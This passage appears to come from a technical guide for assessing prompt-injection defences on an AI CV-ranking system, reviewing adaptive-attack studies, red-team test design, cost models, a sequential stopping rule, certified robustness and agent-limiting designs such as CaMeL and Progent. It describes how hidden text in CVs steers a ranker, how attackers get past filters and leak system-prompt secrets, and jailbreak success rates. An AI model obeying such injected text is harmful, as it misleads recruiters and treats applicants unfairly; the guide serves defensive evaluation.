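| Ma and colleagues | Six rounds of improvement | – | 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini, 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash |

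The studies used different tasks and models, so the attacker's strength is only one reason for the spread. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of attacker strength by testing increasingly strong methods against the same version of Meta-SecAlign on the same 13 datasets. Two fixed attacks succeeded in 4% and 7% of cases, and three search methods in 11% to 21%. An earlier method that trains an attacking model succeeded in 48% of tries. PISmith, their own trained attacker, succeeded in 87% of single tries and in virtually every case within ten tries. The 87% is a rate per try, so repeated tries at test time cannot explain it, although PISmith had also attacked the defence during training.

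A standard version of PISmith's training method succeeded in only 5% of attempts. Its early attacks almost never worked, so it had few successes to learn from and stopped exploring. A company that tested Meta-SecAlign with this version could have truthfully reported that it had used an adaptive attack and that the defence stopped 95% of attempts.

*RAISED* (2026) reports a similar problem in testing another defence with PISmith. The attack received no signal that would help it improve. The paper does not present the failed runs as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claim to fixed attacks. An assessor should expect the same restraint from a company whose automated attacker received no useful signal.

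The underlying model also affects the score, as PIGuard's results with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash show. When Ma and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. Any filter in front of that model would have had an excellent score even if it blocked nothing. The CV company should therefore report its ranker's score both with and without the filter.

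With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded more often when the task left more to the documents the agent read. It succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole action, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document required. Ranking CVs matches neither case exactly, but it is probably closer to the second, more vulnerable one, because a recruiter cannot say in advance what score a CV deserves and relies on the ranker to work it out from the applicant's own text.

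A defence can also hold for a long time before it fails. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran ten attacks per round against a chatbot with security rules at both ends of its system prompt. After 25 rounds, 0.4% of attacks had caused a leak, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a severity scale from 0 to 1. In round 277, a leak scored 0.95. A company that had stopped testing after the first 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, would have seen only trivial leaks.

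### An output filter that leaked nothing

Deep and colleagues ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations of a chatbot, including one with no defence. The chatbot's system prompt contained three secrets, such as a database access code, and the attacker was a language model that learned from each response. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

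Four configurations relied on the chatbot's own model for defense. They used security rules, markers around user input, an order of priority among instructions, or security rules at both ends of the prompt. Attacks on all four reached a severity of at least 0.9 in fewer than 300 rounds. A filter on incoming messages failed even sooner, in round 39.

The researchers recorded no leaks when they used an output filter, which is ordinary program code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. They tested it alone and combined with all the other defences, running each configuration three times for 500 rounds. They report 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000, so 15,000 is probably the figure for each configuration.

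The result supports only the conclusion that the filter reliably blocks word-for-word leaks of secrets. An attacker can persuade a model to reveal a secret, but persuasion has no effect on the filter's text comparison. The usual upper bound on the success rate when no attack succeeds, about 0.02% here, does not apply because each round of attacks built on earlier ones.

The zero is much less impressive given how the researchers counted leaks. Their scoring program searched for the exact secrets, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter searched for the same kind of match, so it would have blocked almost anything the scoring program could recognise. Both would have missed a secret that the model paraphrased or encoded, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The test was therefore almost certain to find no leaks, whether or not secrets escaped in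 another form. To find out, an assessor would have to score the responses with a method the filter doesn't use, such as having people try to recover the secrets from the responses that got through.

The filter would also do little for the CV ranker. It could keep the ranker's system prompt confidential, but it could not recognise a manipulated ranking. The filter works because the company can list what must never appear in a response. The company cannot list forbidden scores, because a score of 92 may be correct for one applicant and the result of an injection for another.

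### Objections to the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from small models, and larger ones are harder to attack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacking GPT-5 directly worked better, with about 5% of tries succeeding, compared with 45.2% for Qwen3-4B. But in about 30% of cases, at least one of four tries against GPT-5 succeeded.

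The best models have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) accept that the early fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people developed in Gray Swan's public competition work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for an injection, and tried it in 100 simulated tasks. More capable attacking agents succeeded more often against every target model, and the strongest reliably beat models that had looked robust in public tests. Gray Swan's Shade also became far more successful against Claude Opus 5 after longer training. There is therefore good reason to expect fewer successful attacks on a large, recent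 model, but it still needs to be tested against a strong attacker.

Two features of the DeepMind tests probably raised the success rates. The team switched off the separate safeguards that normally surround Gemini, and it counted an attack as successful if the model took any action the attacker wanted, even a harmless one. A model that follows a harmless injected instruction might still refuse a dangerous one. But counting harmless actions makes the tests more relevant to the CV ranker, because a request to score an applicant highly does not look dangerous.

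Another objection is that researchers give attackers more access and computing power than real attackers have. Nasr and colleagues gave the search attack each filter's confidence score for having found an injection, and set no tight limit on computing power. One gradient method they describe needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a single short attack. The applicant in the company's claim has 100 CVs and learns only whether each one reached the shortlist. The results show that an attacker can break these defences, but this applicant may not be able to.

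But the applicant may have other ways to practise. Several of the filters are free to download. If the ranker uses one of them, an applicant can refine an injection at home until it passes the filter, and only then submit the CV. Ma and colleagues also obtained their results with a far weaker attacker, who had no access to the model's internals and did not know which defence was in place. An assessor can accept the objection if the company can show that the attacker it assumes is realistic. The company then needs to test against that attacker, because a fixed list of attacks does not test against one who learns.

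Companies can also argue that researchers mostly test defences one at a time, while real products combine several. The output-filter study gives this some support. With every defence except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst scored 0.10. A single secret counts for 0.30, so no secret got out in a form the scoring program could recognise, although each defence had failed badly on its own. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) also reports that a layered defence stopped 94% of injections from a fixed set and 87% of adaptive ones. That gap is small, but the attacker was an open model with 31 billion parameters, and a modest attacker can make the gap look small.

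Nasr and colleagues report the opposite for filters. Their attacks got past every detector they tried, even when they combined several. Layers probably help most when they work in different ways, so that text written to get past one does not also get past the next. The ranker's converter, filter and model might differ in this way, but the company can confirm this only by attacking all three together.

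### What an assessor may infer from a static score

A poor static score is strong evidence against a system, because anyone can copy an attack from a published list. A good score shows that the tested version resists those attacks, and it probably resists close copies of them too. This has some value for the CV ranker, because many dishonest applicants will paste in a trick they found online and never try another.

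An adaptive score cannot be calculated from a static one. In these studies, the attack success rate sometimes barely changed when the attacker adapted and sometimes rose by more than 90 percentage points. Static scores do not reliably rank defences either. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, PIGuard and Meta-SecAlign let through almost the same share of fixed attacks (3.3% and 3.5%), but PIGuard let through nearly three times as many adaptive attacks as Meta-SecAlign.

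In the illustrative case, the company's 2% limit concerns an applicant who adapts, and the testers never simulated one. The ranker's result of 490 out of 500 therefore doesn't show that it meets the limit. The assessor can record that this version ignored 98% of the white-text instructions on a dated list. They should record the claim about the adaptive applicant as untested rather than failed, because a good static score is no evidence that the ranker is weak.

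## Ordering and running a test against an adaptive attacker

The company still has to test its claim that an adaptive applicant reaches the shortlist in no more than 2% of trials. Whoever orders the test should settle its terms in writing before the first attack. Otherwise the company can decide afterwards that a successful attack was out of scope.

### Fixing the goal and the boundary

The claim already sets the goal and boundary of the test. The attackers try to move a CV from about 80th place into the top ten, and they upload it to version 4.1 as a real applicant would.

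The claim covers only added instructions, which may be too narrow. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found that about 1% contained hidden text meant to influence the screening (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). In more than 90% of these cases, the hidden text contained no instructions, only extra skills or invented experience. A red team that tried only instructions would miss what most cheating applicants do, so the assessor should ask the company to extend the claim to hidden text of any kind. The red team could start with the 16 variants in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), which combines four types of attack (instructions, invisible keywords, fabricated experience and altered job requirements) with four places in a candidate's profile.

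In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) compares each CV with and without the added text, as the ranker's testers do. He also counts an attack as successful if it raises the score by more than ten points out of 100. The ranker's testers should record such near misses separately, because an attack that moves a CV from 80th to 12th fails under the claim, but a slightly better one might succeed.

The other CVs in the pool also affect the result. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models ranked pools of ten equally qualified candidates. One sentence telling the model to treat a candidate as superior moved that candidate up by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek, the gain fell almost to zero once about 80% of the candidates used the same trick. The testers should therefore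 place one doctored CV among 199 honest ones, because other doctored CVs would make the ranker look more resistant to attack than it is.

### Deciding what the attackers know and see

Even a black-box attacker can normally read the model's output, but a job applicant sees less. Zhang and colleagues assume that applicants know employers use automated screening but cannot query the system, which is probably accurate for most people in their data. The applicant in the company's claim is a stronger attacker, because they learn after each CV whether it reached the shortlist.

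The company should give the testers the filter's design, though it may want to withhold it on the grounds that a real applicant would not have it. Former employees and customers can reveal a design, and a real attacker can spend months working out what a hired tester has to discover in two weeks. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system.

The company can control how much feedback applicants receive, so the test can limit it too. A workable arrangement is to give the attackers the documentation, the filter's code and a private copy of the ranker to practise on, because the company can't guarantee that these will stay secret. In the scored campaigns, the attackers then learn only whether each CV reached the shortlist.

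### Choosing automated and human attackers

A skilled person can make a large difference even with known techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading chat models for the research organisation FAR.AI in June and July 2026. A program randomly combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from the same techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject area.

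| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These attacks were fixed in advance, so the zeros don't show that the last two models resist an adaptive attacker. Comparing the columns is more useful here, because it suggests how much a test can miss if nobody with experience chooses the attacks.

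Programs can try attacks in large numbers. FAR.AI kept its costs down by trying each attack on eight requests per subject area, then testing the more successful ones on 24 new requests, and only then using the full set of 72. The ranker's testers could likewise try each new idea on eight vacancies and drop the ones that barely change a CV's position in the ranking.

AI agents can now also write the attack programs. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of existing attack methods, their past results and a script for scoring new ones, and developed better methods without human help. Against one safety model, these methods succeeded in up to 80% of cases, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. *Claudini* proposes this kind of search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. The attacks need the target model's parameters, which the company has for the ranker, so it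 can run the search on its own computers.

Human attackers can be employees, hired specialists or members of the public. Nasr and colleagues ran their public competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the AI agent's reasoning as it processed their text, and shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked. A small hired team is more practical for the ranker, and it should include someone who has worked in recruitment and knows what an ordinary CV looks like.

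### Setting the attacker's budget

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, and they treat the resources an attack needs as a separate question. They accept that some defences, like encryption, are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anybody has, but a defence that fails after a day on a rented cluster of processors is not secure in this sense.

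The AI Act requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider can reasonably reply to the researchers that no applicant will rent a computing cluster to get a job interview. But if the provider sets the attacker's budget itself, it can choose one small enough that its product is sure to pass the test.

The company needs both kinds of test. Attackers with generous resources should look for weaknesses during development, when engineers can still fix them. The test of the claim should then use a budget that the company derives from what an attacker stands to gain and what each try costs.

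#### From gain and cost to a number of tries

As an illustration, suppose reaching the shortlist raises an applicant's chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, and the job is worth €10,000 more to the applicant than the next best option. The place on the shortlist is then worth about €1,000, and a rational applicant will not spend more than that to get it. If each CV costs €10 in time and in setting up a new account, €1,000 pays for 100 CVs, which is the budget in the company's claim.

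The result depends on the cost per try, which AI agents are lowering. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, which makes attacks profitable even when most fail. If an agent can rewrite and submit a CV for €0.50, the same €1,000 buys 2,000 tries.

The company can respond by testing with 2,000 CVs, or by limiting how many each applicant can submit, for example by checking identities. An enforced limit justifies testing with fewer CVs, but it also becomes part of the system under test, so the attackers should try to get around it.

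Attackers can also share the work of developing an attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes a method from vehicle security that scores an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge and equipment it requires. The first person to attack a component may need weeks or months of study, but once someone publishes the procedure, others need only the instructions and the same equipment. In the paper's examples, publication moves the score by up to 16 points, which can change the attack's rating because the bands for high, medium and low are 14, 6 and 5 points wide.

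The equivalent for the ranker is a seller of doctored CV templates. If 500 applicants pay €20 each, the seller takes in €10,000 and can spend far more on developing attacks than any one applicant could. The order for the test should therefore state two budgets, one for preparing attacks on a private copy and one for submitting CVs in the scored campaigns.

#### The cost of a successful attack

The test results can show whether attacking the ranker would pay. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per case, *b*, by the attack success rate, *s*, to get the expected cost of one success:

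*c* = *b* / *s*.

If attackers use about 100 CVs per campaign and succeed in 2% of campaigns, they need about 5,000 CVs per success. Without the filter, they might need only four, in which case the filter increases the number of CVs needed 1,250-fold.

| Cost per CV (illustrative) | CVs that €1,000 buys | Cost of one success |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | 100 | €50,000 |
| €0.50 | 2,000 | €2,500 |
| €0.10 | 10,000 | €500 |

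In the last row the attack is worthwhile, although the ranker is exactly as robust as in the first row. These figures are averages, so if all the successes come from one kind of vacancy, an applicant who knows which kind will pay much less.

Published cost figures depend on what the attacker already has. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal attack by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only for somebody who already had FAR.AI's tools. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the attacker's computing operations instead of using prices, which change quickly. This measure suits automated attacks better than attacks by people.

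Testers can also forecast how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this from a small number of tries, using a single jailbreak benchmark. The forecast can help testers decide how large a test to run, but it does not replace the full campaigns.

### Checking that the attackers can win

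Before the scored campaigns, the attackers should try to beat a version of the ranker with its filter and protective instructions switched off. If they can't, their failure against the complete product is poor evidence that the defences work.

Narisetty and colleagues encountered this problem in one of their three sets of office tasks. No attack succeeded there even without a defence, because the small model they tested read the planted instruction and kept answering the user's question. Their adaptive attack also succeeded less often than the standard one against the same defence (2.6% compared with 4.2%). They suspect that disguising the instruction made the agent less likely to follow it, and acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack.

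A baseline from a simulation can mislead in the opposite direction, so the ranker's baseline has to use the real language model. Barach tested a defence on 104 synthetic documents, with a simple program as the screener. Every injected CV manipulated the undefended screener, and none did so once the defence put the applicant's text inside a marked block. The defence was bound to succeed because the program looked for instructions only outside that block.

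For the ranker, the order might require the attackers to reach the shortlist in at least 80% of campaigns run without the defences. If the language model resists them even then, the testers need stronger attackers. The testers can also check that the attackers are competent by trying them on a weaker model.

### Running the campaigns and checking the successes

The company freezes the version being tested, and the testers record every CV, the feedback they received and the resulting position. They also record failed campaigns. A log of attackers trying one idea 100 times is weaker evidence than a log of attackers changing their approach.

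People then check the successes by hand. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human verdicts on 600 responses. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The ranker's testers compare positions instead, but this can also produce false successes. If a malformed PDF crashes the scoring service and the fail-safe shows an unranked list, one CV in 20 will land in the top ten by chance. The crash is a real weakness, but it belongs in a separate category from prompt injection.

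The reviewers should also note whether a recruiter who opened the CV would see the added text. All the attacks that escaped Barach's detectors were visible on the page, which he considers a dilemma for the attacker. A visible attack still counts under the company's claim because the recruiter may not read that far or may mistake the text for ordinary boasting.

### Zhou and colleagues' stopping rule

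The earlier figure of 149 campaigns without a success applies only if the testers fix the number of campaigns in advance. In adaptive testing, red teams prefer to concentrate on whatever looks weak and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests are not valid when testers work this way, because anyone who checks after every observation will eventually find a "significant" result, even if nothing is wrong.

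*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that remains valid no matter how the auditor picks the cases or when they stop. The method tests two opposed hypotheses.

The hypothesis in the model is that the system has no failure mode. A failure mode is a group of inputs that makes up at least a share *ε* of all natural inputs and on which the system's pass rate is below a required rate *q*. If the results refute this hypothesis, the system is not robust.

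The auditor hypothesizes that their strategy will find a failure mode within *m* tests, meaning that from test *m* at the latest, every group the auditor picks has a pass rate below *q*. If the results refute this hypothesis, the system has passed this particular audit.

#### Wealth as evidence

The method treats the auditor as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. Before each test, the auditor picks a group of inputs and bets that the system will fail on it more often than the required rate allows. If the system meets the required rate on every group, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the auditor's expected wealth never exceeds 1, whichever groups the auditor picks and whenever the testing stops. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process.

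A gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets has a probability of at most *α* of ever reaching 1/*α* times their starting wealth. For *α* = 0.05, Zhou and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the system is robust as soon as the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value, so they wrongly reject a robust system at most 5% of the time.

In the simplest version, the auditor also chooses an alternative pass rate below *q*. Each result multiplies the wealth by the probability of that result under the alternative, divided by its probability under *q*. With a required rate of 0.9 and an alternative of 0.7, a failure multiplies the wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3 and a pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9. The bet is fair if the true pass rate is 0.9, since the expected multiplier is then 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.

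| Test | Result | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 3.00 |
| 2 | Pass | 2.33 |
| 3 | Fail | 7.00 |
| 4 | Pass | 5.44 |
| 5 | Pass | 4.23 |
| 6 | Fail | 12.70 |
| 7 | Pass | 9.88 |
| 8 | Fail | 29.64 |

The wealth passes 20 at the eighth test, so the auditor can reject robustness at that point. Failures in the first three tests would have been enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

The choice of alternative affects which violations the auditor can detect. With an alternative of 0.7, the wealth tends to grow only if the true pass rate is below about 81%. A group with a pass rate of 85% violates the requirement, but the gambler would probably lose money on it.

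Early passes also make it harder to reach a wealth of 20. Ten in a row reduce the wealth to 0.08, after which the auditor would need six consecutive failures to get there. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed versions that estimate the alternative from earlier results, spread the initial stake over several possible starting points, or do both. In their simulations, the version that does both found failure modes more often than the other adaptive methods.

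#### When a system passes

Refuting the auditor's hypothesis takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid statistical test can do this reliably before test *m*, because the auditor might still find a weakness in the remaining tests. From test *m* onwards, a second gambler starts with 1 and bets that the system will pass. If the gambler bets as though the pass rate is 98%, each pass multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 1.09 and each failure by 0.2. Reaching 20 takes 36 passes in a row. With *m* = 40, a system that made no mistakes would pass after about 75 tests. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the overall error rate stays at 5% even with both statistical tests.

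A pass establishes general robustness only if, whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's strategy eventually settles on groups where the system fails. Under that condition, passing the audit becomes equivalent to having no failure mode as *m* grows. Some algorithms meet the condition, such as random sampling combined with a model that learns where failures occur, but nobody can prove that a team of human attackers does.

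In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a planted weakness. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 tests.

The team also tried the method on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the ones where the model performed poorly.

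#### Rare inputs and the CV ranker

The method covers groups of inputs above a minimum frequency, which Zhou and colleagues set at 5% in their experiments, but an attacker can use an input that almost never occurs naturally. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, fewer than about one CV in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction. Suppose a ranker obeyed every hidden instruction and handled all other CVs correctly. Even if a group making up 5% of CVs contained every CV with a hidden instruction, its pass rate would be about 98%. At a required pass rate of 90%, the ranker would have no failure mode under this method, yet any applicant who knew to hide an instruction could exploit it.

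Lowering *ε* helps only up to a point, because a newly invented attack has a natural frequency of zero. Testers can instead apply the method to the attacks the red team produces, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the conclusion then concerns whatever generated the test cases. A pass therefore covers only the mixture of attacks this team happened to try. Any failure the team finds is real, though it may be rarer than *ε*.

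For the ranker, the method is therefore most useful for stopping a test early when the ranker has little chance of passing. The claim requires attacks to fail in 98% of campaigns, and the testers might choose 90% as the alternative. Each successful campaign then multiplies the wealth by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each unsuccessful one by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. If the attackers reach the shortlist in campaigns 4, 9 and 15, the wealth is about 14 after the ninth campaign and 45 after the fifteenth. The assessor can then reject the claim and skip the other 134 campaigns.

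This works only if the claim holds for each kind of vacancy it covers. If the 2% were an average over all vacancies, attackers who concentrated on the easiest kind would not have refuted it.

### Repairing and testing again

After a successful attack, the company repairs the ranker and the testers start again. The testers should give the engineers enough examples of the attack to find the cause, but keep some back. In the new round, they first rerun the old attacks to check that the repair works. Then they read about the repair and develop new attacks against it. Adding a few new people helps, because a team that has spent a month on one idea tends to return to it.

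Each repaired version is a different system, so the gambler's wealth goes back to 1 and the count of campaigns to zero.

Repeated rounds also give a weak system more chances to pass by luck. A ranker whose true rate is just above 2% has about a 5% chance of getting through 149 campaigns without a successful attack. If the company's repairs make no difference and it runs five rounds, the chance of at least one clean round is about 23%. The report should therefore list every round. If the company expects up to five, the assessor can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing a 1% risk per round, which raises the required number of clean campaigns from 149 to 228.

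### What red-team tests cost

The security firm TrustedSec says a red-team assessment costs $40,000 to $80,000 for a company with 100 to 1,000 employees, and advanced work costs $100,000 or more. The price depends on the scope, the complexity of the target, the duration, the detail of the report and whether the testers return to check the fixes. These are a seller's figures for general security testing, so they are only a rough guide to the price of attacking an AI system. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, prizes came to $500 per challenge, excluding the cost of staff and computing.

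Labour accounts for most of the cost in the illustrative case. The 149 scored campaigns use up to 14,900 CVs, so if scoring one CV costs €0.05, the computing costs at most about €750. A campaign run by a person for four hours at €150 an hour costs €600, so 149 of these would cost about €89,000 and 30 would cost €18,000.

The company could order 30 human campaigns and 149 automated ones, running the human campaigns first so that the programs can build on the human attackers' ideas. Even if all 30 human campaigns failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence, so they could not support the claim on their own. The 149 automated campaigns would support it only against attackers like those programs, and only if the campaigns are varied enough to count as independent.

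### How reports should describe the scope

The FAR.AI report is a good example of how to describe a test's scope. Timm and colleagues name each model version, the week in which they tested it and its reasoning setting. They explain that they sent requests directly to the models and excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They also give the judge's error rates and warn that meeting their standard does not guarantee a secure model. Narisetty and colleagues also state plainly that they tested one defence on one small model with one kind of adaptive attack, and that they left out a set of travel tasks because it took too long to run.

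The order for the ranker's test can use the same headings as the eventual report, so an assessor can compare what the company ordered with what the testers did.

| Item | Entry for the ranker (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.1 with its converter, filter, system prompt and submission limits |
| Goal | Move a CV from about 80th place into the top ten with hidden or visible text |
| Conditions | English-language PDFs, office jobs, 199 honest competitors |
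| Knowledge | Full documentation and the filter's code |
| Feedback | Practice on a private copy; in scored campaigns, only whether the CV reached the shortlist |
| Attackers | Three people for 30 campaigns, then automated attackers for 149 |
| Budget | €10,000 for preparation, then 100 CVs per campaign |
| Baseline | Success in at least 80% of campaigns with the defences switched off |
| Stopping rule | Reject the claim when the wealth reaches 20; support it after 149 automated campaigns without a success |
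| Not tested | Poisoned training data, stolen passwords, other languages and file formats |

Published versions of such reports often leave out the working attacks, for good reason. FAR.AI gave the AI companies an unredacted version before publication and offers it to government bodies and established security researchers on request. The ranker's assessor needs the full version too, because a percentage alone doesn't show whether the attackers tried anything new.

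## Judging proofs and protections built into the system's design

An attack test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Two other kinds of evidence are meant to cover untried attacks as well. A mathematical proof can establish that no input change below a certain size will alter a model's answer, and ordinary program code outside the model can block an action whatever text the model has read. Either can support a stronger statement than an attack score can, but often about a narrower property than the provider claims.

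### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a guarantee against small numerical changes. Suppose the CV ranker's file converter uses a classifier to recognise letters in scanned CVs. Each letter is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.
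2. Classify each noisy copy and take the most common answer, say "e".
3. Use the votes to calculate *p*, a lower bound on the probability that the classifier reads a noisy copy as "e".
4. Calculate the radius *r* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). No change to the original picture smaller than *r* can alter the majority answer.

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

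The formula works because the noise blurs the difference between the original picture and an altered one. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance *d*, many noisy copies could have come from either version, so the probability of "e" can fall only gradually as *d* grows. In the worst case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*). In this example, a change of 0.5 can lower it from 99% to about 91%, and it takes a change of about 1.16 to lower it to 50%, where "e" could lose its majority. The formula holds for every change of size *d*, including ones nobody has thought of.

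The provider has to estimate *p* from a sample, so an assessor should check that the estimate is a lower bound. If the classifier labels 995 of 1,000 noisy copies as "e", *p* is at least 98.95% at 95% confidence, and the radius is 1.15. Putting the raw 99.5% into the formula would give 1.29. The confidence level also matters when a provider certifies many pictures, because at 95% about 50 of 1,000 certificates could be wrong.

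More noise can shrink the radius. If the provider doubles *σ* to 1 and the classifier then recognises only 80% of the noisier copies, the radius falls to 0.84.

The guarantee covers only the version that adds noise and takes a vote. If the company certifies that version but sells the plain classifier to save computing time, the certificate does not apply to the product.

### Formal verification and built-in limits

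Formal verification proves that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a defined range. One approach calculates the range of values that each part of the network can output. Suppose one unit computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output must lie between 0.6 and 1.1, so it can never fall below 0.5. The verifier repeats this calculation through the whole network. The calculated ranges usually become wider than the true ones, so a failed proof does not show that the network is unsafe. Exact methods avoid this problem but become too slow for large networks.

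ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks. It is a methodology, so a provider that follows the standard still has to state which property it proved and for which inputs.

Engineers can also build a limit into the network itself. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, changing the input by a distance *d* changes each output score by at most a known constant *L* times *d*. If *L* is 1 and the best score leads the next by 0.6, no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse their order. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that such a network yields its certificate in a single run, whereas smoothing needs many runs. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), these networks and randomised smoothing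 currently give the best results for changes measured by this kind of distance.

Researchers compare the methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and can certify at a given radius. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and others reached 71% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz-bounded networks to billion-parameter models and tests them on ImageNet at radii of about 0.14 and 1. The researchers trained a separate model for each radius, and some of the results at radius 1 cover only 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An assessor therefore needs to know the radius, the test data and the exact model to interpret a certified accuracy, because a provider could otherwise quote one network's accuracy beside another's radius.

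### Small changes and rewritten CVs

For the letter recogniser, a radius of 1.16 covers an attacker who changes every pixel by about 4% of the brightness range or turns one pixel from black to white. It does not cover turning two pixels from black to white, which is a change of 1.41. Faint scanner noise might fit within the radius, but a crooked scan would not, because it shifts whole strokes. The certificate therefore supports only part of a claim that the ranker copes with poor scans. It shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, since a classifier can consistently read an "e" as a "c".

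The certificate does not support claims about injected instructions. When an applicant adds a line telling the language model to score the CV highly, the letter recogniser may read every letter correctly, and the harm comes from what the language model then does with the words.

Smoothing can be adapted to text by deleting parts at random instead of adding noise. Suppose a ranker scores many copies of a CV, keeping each line with a probability of 20%, and takes a majority vote on whether the CV belongs in the top ten. An added line is missing from 80% of the copies and cannot affect their scores. If the honest CV stays outside the top ten in 90% of copies, the doctored one stays outside in at least 0.8 × 90% = 72%, still a majority, whatever the added line says.

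That is a guarantee against one added line, but with three added lines the bound falls to 46% and the guarantee no longer holds. An applicant who rewrites the whole CV changes far more than three lines. The ranker would also see only about a fifth of each CV at a time, which would probably make it worse at ranking honest applicants.

### How CaMeL and Progent limit an agent

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as functions that send an email or change a record. Two well-known designs, CaMeL and Progent, use program code to check each call before it takes effect.

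CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as CVs, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policies.

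Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to send a summary of all applicants to her colleague Julie. The privileged model writes a program that sends one message, to Julie. If a CV contains an instruction to email the data to a stranger, it may distort the summary, but it cannot add an email to the program. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's own results on AgentDojo, the simulated office, where it completed 77% of tasks with no successful attack within its threat model. The undefended agent completed 84%.

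*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, for example to allow messages only to Julie, and program code blocks any call that no rule allows. The language model can propose new rules as the work proceeds, but a logic solver checks whether they would permit anything the old rules did not. If they would, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval.

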